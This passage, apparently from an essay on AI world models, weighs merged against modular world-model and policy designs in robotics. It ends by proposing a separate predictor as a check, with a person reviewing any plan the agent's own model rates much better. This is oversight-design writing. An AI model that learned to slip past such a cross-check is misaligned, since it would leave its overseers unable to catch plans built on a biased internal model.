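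Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model and controller separately, but they expected the two to merge to some extent. For harder tasks, they proposed a world model that also predicts the agent's actions and rewards. In the longer version of their paper, they write that such a model would learn to imitate its controller and absorb skills such as walking, leaving the controller free to learn more advanced ones. That would be efficient, but the world model would then contain part of the policy.

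Jiang and colleagues show that a more modular design can still perform well. Their method raised the success rate of a weakly trained policy from 40.5% to 69.5% across four groups of LIBERO tasks. A small success classifier, separate from the world model, eventually did about as well as a much larger judge. Liu and colleagues' merged design also produced large gains, but the teams started from different policies and used different tests, so their results don't show which design is better.

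Developers could probably keep reward gradients out of many world models with an acceptable loss of performance, especially if they compensate with more data on failures. Keeping the policy from influencing the training data looks much harder in robotics, because a model that is never trained on the new policy's behaviour soon becomes less useful. Competing developers will also keep favouring whichever design scores best, unless customers or regulators give them a reason to value separation.

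A partial answer is to let the working model merge with the agent and keep a separate predictor as a check. Before the agent carried out an important plan, both models would forecast the result, and a person would review any plan that looked much better in the agent's model than in the separate one. The separate predictor would need fresh, unfiltered recordings to keep up with the agent, but it could learn from them without any reward.
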